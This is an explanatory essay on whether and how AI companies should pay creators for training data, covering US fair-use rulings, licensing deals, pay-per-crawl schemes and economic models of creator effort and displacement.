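In *Wait, not like that*, the technology writer Molly White argues that people who put barriers around open work often shut out the readers they meant to reach. A paywall excludes people who can't afford it, and someone with a disability may be unable to solve a puzzle meant to block bots. Barriers can also keep out search engines, which makes the work harder to find. Stricter licences do not seem to help, because AI companies already train on work whose owners have reserved all rights. White also asks whether it matters if a child learns how compound interest works by reading an editor's contribution on Wikipedia or through ChatGPT.

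People who block crawlers can reply that a site that cannot pay for its servers or writers will soon have no readers. A block that stops only crawlers also leaves the page open to everyone else. But crawlers that pose as ordinary visitors are hard to identify, so site owners turn to logins and puzzles, which burden people too.

White also fears that AI companies will "bleed dry" the projects they rely on. She wants the companies to pay for the load they impose and credit their sources, and she suggests that contributors bargain with them collectively, as unions do. Khattar and Kostakis agree that charging AI companies for heavy use is not enclosure in itself. They think it becomes enclosure when a few companies negotiate opaque terms without meaningful oversight by the community.

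### What American courts have decided

AI companies have less reason to pay if the law lets them train without permission. American law permits some unauthorised copying as "fair use". *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) explains that courts consider, among other things, whether the copier has done something new with the work and whether the copying harms the market for it.

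In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training AI models on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that fair use covered the books Anthropic had bought to train its models but not those it had downloaded from pirate sites. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge found that Meta's use of pirated books was fair, but stressed that better evidence from the authors who sued could have changed the result. Dai and colleagues point out that such case-by-case rulings leave developers and creators unsure of their legal position.

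Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026). The settlement concerned how the company obtained the books, so it does not establish that training requires payment. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries. But the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI requires payment remains open.

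### Ways of paying

Many companies have signed private licences anyway. The Associated Press has sold OpenAI access to its archive, and Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year, according to ODI. Such deals suit the owners of large collections. A blogger has too little text to be worth negotiating over, and the people who wrote Reddit's posts have no automatic claim to the money. If Reddit divided it among 60 million contributors, each would get a dollar a year.

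Some platforms do share the money. Shutterstock, which sells stock images, licenses its collection to AI developers and pays contributors according to how much they supplied. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, warns that paying by volume can encourage people to upload masses of AI images. A fairer method would pay creators according to how much their work influenced each AI output. To measure that influence directly, a developer would have to retrain the model without the work and compare the results, which is far too expensive for millions of works.

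Wikipedia's text remains free to copy, but Wikimedia Enterprise charges companies for fast, reliable bulk delivery of it. The fees can cover server costs, but Wikimedia cannot charge much more than a company would spend on collecting the pages itself. Khattar and Kostakis worry that a foundation that depends on a few AI companies will give in when one threatens to leave. They propose capping the share of the budget that any one client can provide.

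A site can also charge crawlers by the page. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, began testing a system that quotes a crawler a price before sending the page. Suppose a blog has 2,000 pages and five companies each fetch all of them once a month at one cent a page. The blog would earn $1,200 a year. By the earlier estimate, losing 1,000 page views a day would cost it between $3,300 and $11,200 a year. The charge would have to be several times higher to cover that loss, and the companies might then fetch the pages less often or not at all.

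A statutory licence lets anyone use a work at a set rate without asking its owner, as American law already does for new recordings of published songs. This solves the anticommons problem because no owner can refuse, but it would override photographers who object to AI training at any price. Someone also has to set the rate. Dai and colleagues note that this is easier while books and articles have other buyers, whose payments show what the work is worth. If AI companies became the main buyers, there would be no independent price to copy.

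The best legal rule may depend on the kind of AI. Liang and Lu describe a model by Gans in which copyright helps both creators and society when developers train on a small, identifiable collection. When developers train on much of the web, licensing in advance is impractical and copyright's effect is unclear. Gans suggests allowing such training and letting creators claim compensation afterwards if it harms them. Liang and Lu also describe a model by Yang and Zhang in which free use for training helps when human-made material is plentiful but can do harm when new material is scarce.

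### Why strict ownership may not be enough

Dai and colleagues argue that creators put in too little effort both when their work can be taken for free and when ownership is strict. In their model, an AI company uses creators' work to improve its answers. If the company can take the work for free, creators make no effort at all, because payment is their only reward in the model, an assumption that fits Wikipedia's volunteers poorly.

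The case against strict ownership rests on the company's power as the only buyer. Suppose every hour an essayist works adds $100 to the company's revenue. As she tires, the pay she needs to keep working rises steadily, from nothing at the start to $100 an hour at the end of the tenth hour. Ten hours would therefore be best for the two of them together. But to get ten hours, the company would have to pay $100 for each, which would leave it no profit. It makes the most profit by offering $50 an hour, in which case she works five hours and it keeps $250.

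The shortfall is smaller for people whose work resembles everyone else's. If a thousand essayists make much the same points, extra effort from any of them adds little, so the ideal amount of effort is low. When the company buys less of this work, each remaining hour quickly becomes more valuable, so the company has less to gain from cutting further. In a large market of similar creators, each puts in about 79 per cent of the ideal effort, compared with about 50 per cent for a fully original creator. Dai and colleagues call this the "originality penalty". The penalty is that original creators' effort falls further short of the ideal, not that they earn a lower hourly rate.

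The problem can worsen over time if the company cannot recognise originality and pays everyone the same price. As similar work accumulates, each additional piece is worth less, and the price may fall too low to keep original creators from taking other jobs. If they all leave, the AI's quality cannot rise above a certain limit, no matter how much similar work the company buys. A company that could identify original work would have a reason to pay more for it, and these creators would stay.

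Dai and colleagues propose an organisation that bargains for all creators, somewhat like those that collect royalties for songwriters. It could offer the essayist the full $100 an hour, so that she works ten hours, and deduct a fixed $250. She would receive $750 for effort that cost her $500, so her gain would rise from $125 to $250, and the company would still make $250. The organisation would have to know how original and valuable each person's work is, which Dai and colleagues accept is a central difficulty. It would probably also need an exemption from competition law. If several AI companies competed for the same work, they might bid up the price without any such organisation.

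### How payment can cost creators their customers

In March 2026 the European Parliament called for AI companies to pay creators and let them opt out of training. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a policy could reduce sales of human-made work. It models a platform that sells two photographers' pictures alongside images from an AI trained on them. One photographer's pictures are better, but the platform charges the same price for both photographers' work. An AI image fits each customer's taste exactly.

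If the platform pays nothing for training, the photographers earn money only from sales. A photographer who leaves takes her pictures out of the training data, which makes the AI worse. The platform therefore keeps human-made pictures cheap enough for the weaker photographer to stay in business. If the platform has to share its AI income, the weaker photographer will stay even if nobody buys her pictures. The platform can then raise the price of human-made pictures and steer her customers to the AI.

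The following figures come from applying the paper's formulas to its example, scaled to 1,000 customers and prices in dollars. Photographers receive 30 per cent of the income from their own sales. If the platform pays for training, photographers also split 30 per cent of its AI income equally.

| | Before AI | AI, no payment for training | AI, payment for training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Price of a photographer's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
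| Price of an AI image | – | $55 | $55 |
| Customers of the better photographer | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the weaker photographer | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the AI | – | 602 | 925 |
| Better photographer's income | $3,506 | $3,675 | $9,038 |
| Weaker photographer's income | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |

Payment for training reduces the photographers' sales by about four-fifths, yet both earn far more. Customers are worse off because human-made pictures become expensive and the AI image costs as much as it is worth to them. The platform's profit falls by about 9 per cent in this example, so it would pay only if the law required it. Whether the policy has backfired depends on whether it was meant to support photographers' incomes or to keep people buying their pictures.

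The effect weakens if the AI is hard to use. In the example, the weaker photographer wins back customers once the effort of writing prompts is equivalent to paying about $36 an image. The result also depends on the platform losing a photographer's data when she leaves. If it could keep using her old pictures, it would have less reason to protect her sales even without a payment rule. The example also has only two photographers, so each is hard to replace. A platform with a million photographers would lose little if one left, so it might not protect most photographers' sales even without a payment rule.

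Chaimanowong reaches a more hopeful result with a model in which a platform pays for new work. Creators can make something by hand at a cost or get a random piece from an AI for free. Without payment, most use the AI, which leaves too much work on some subjects and too little on others. The platform can increase the amount of valuable handmade work by paying some creators a bonus, without having to detect AI use. The bonus favours people who work by hand because they know what they will produce, whereas AI users in the model take whatever comes out. Image generators already follow detailed instructions, so in practice AI users could aim for the bonus too.

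Luo and colleagues leave open whether paying photographers for AI training on their pictures would keep them making new ones, because their photographers decide only whether to stay on the platform. A photographer who earns a share of AI income from pictures she uploaded years ago has little reason to take another, though she would have more if the payment depended on new work.
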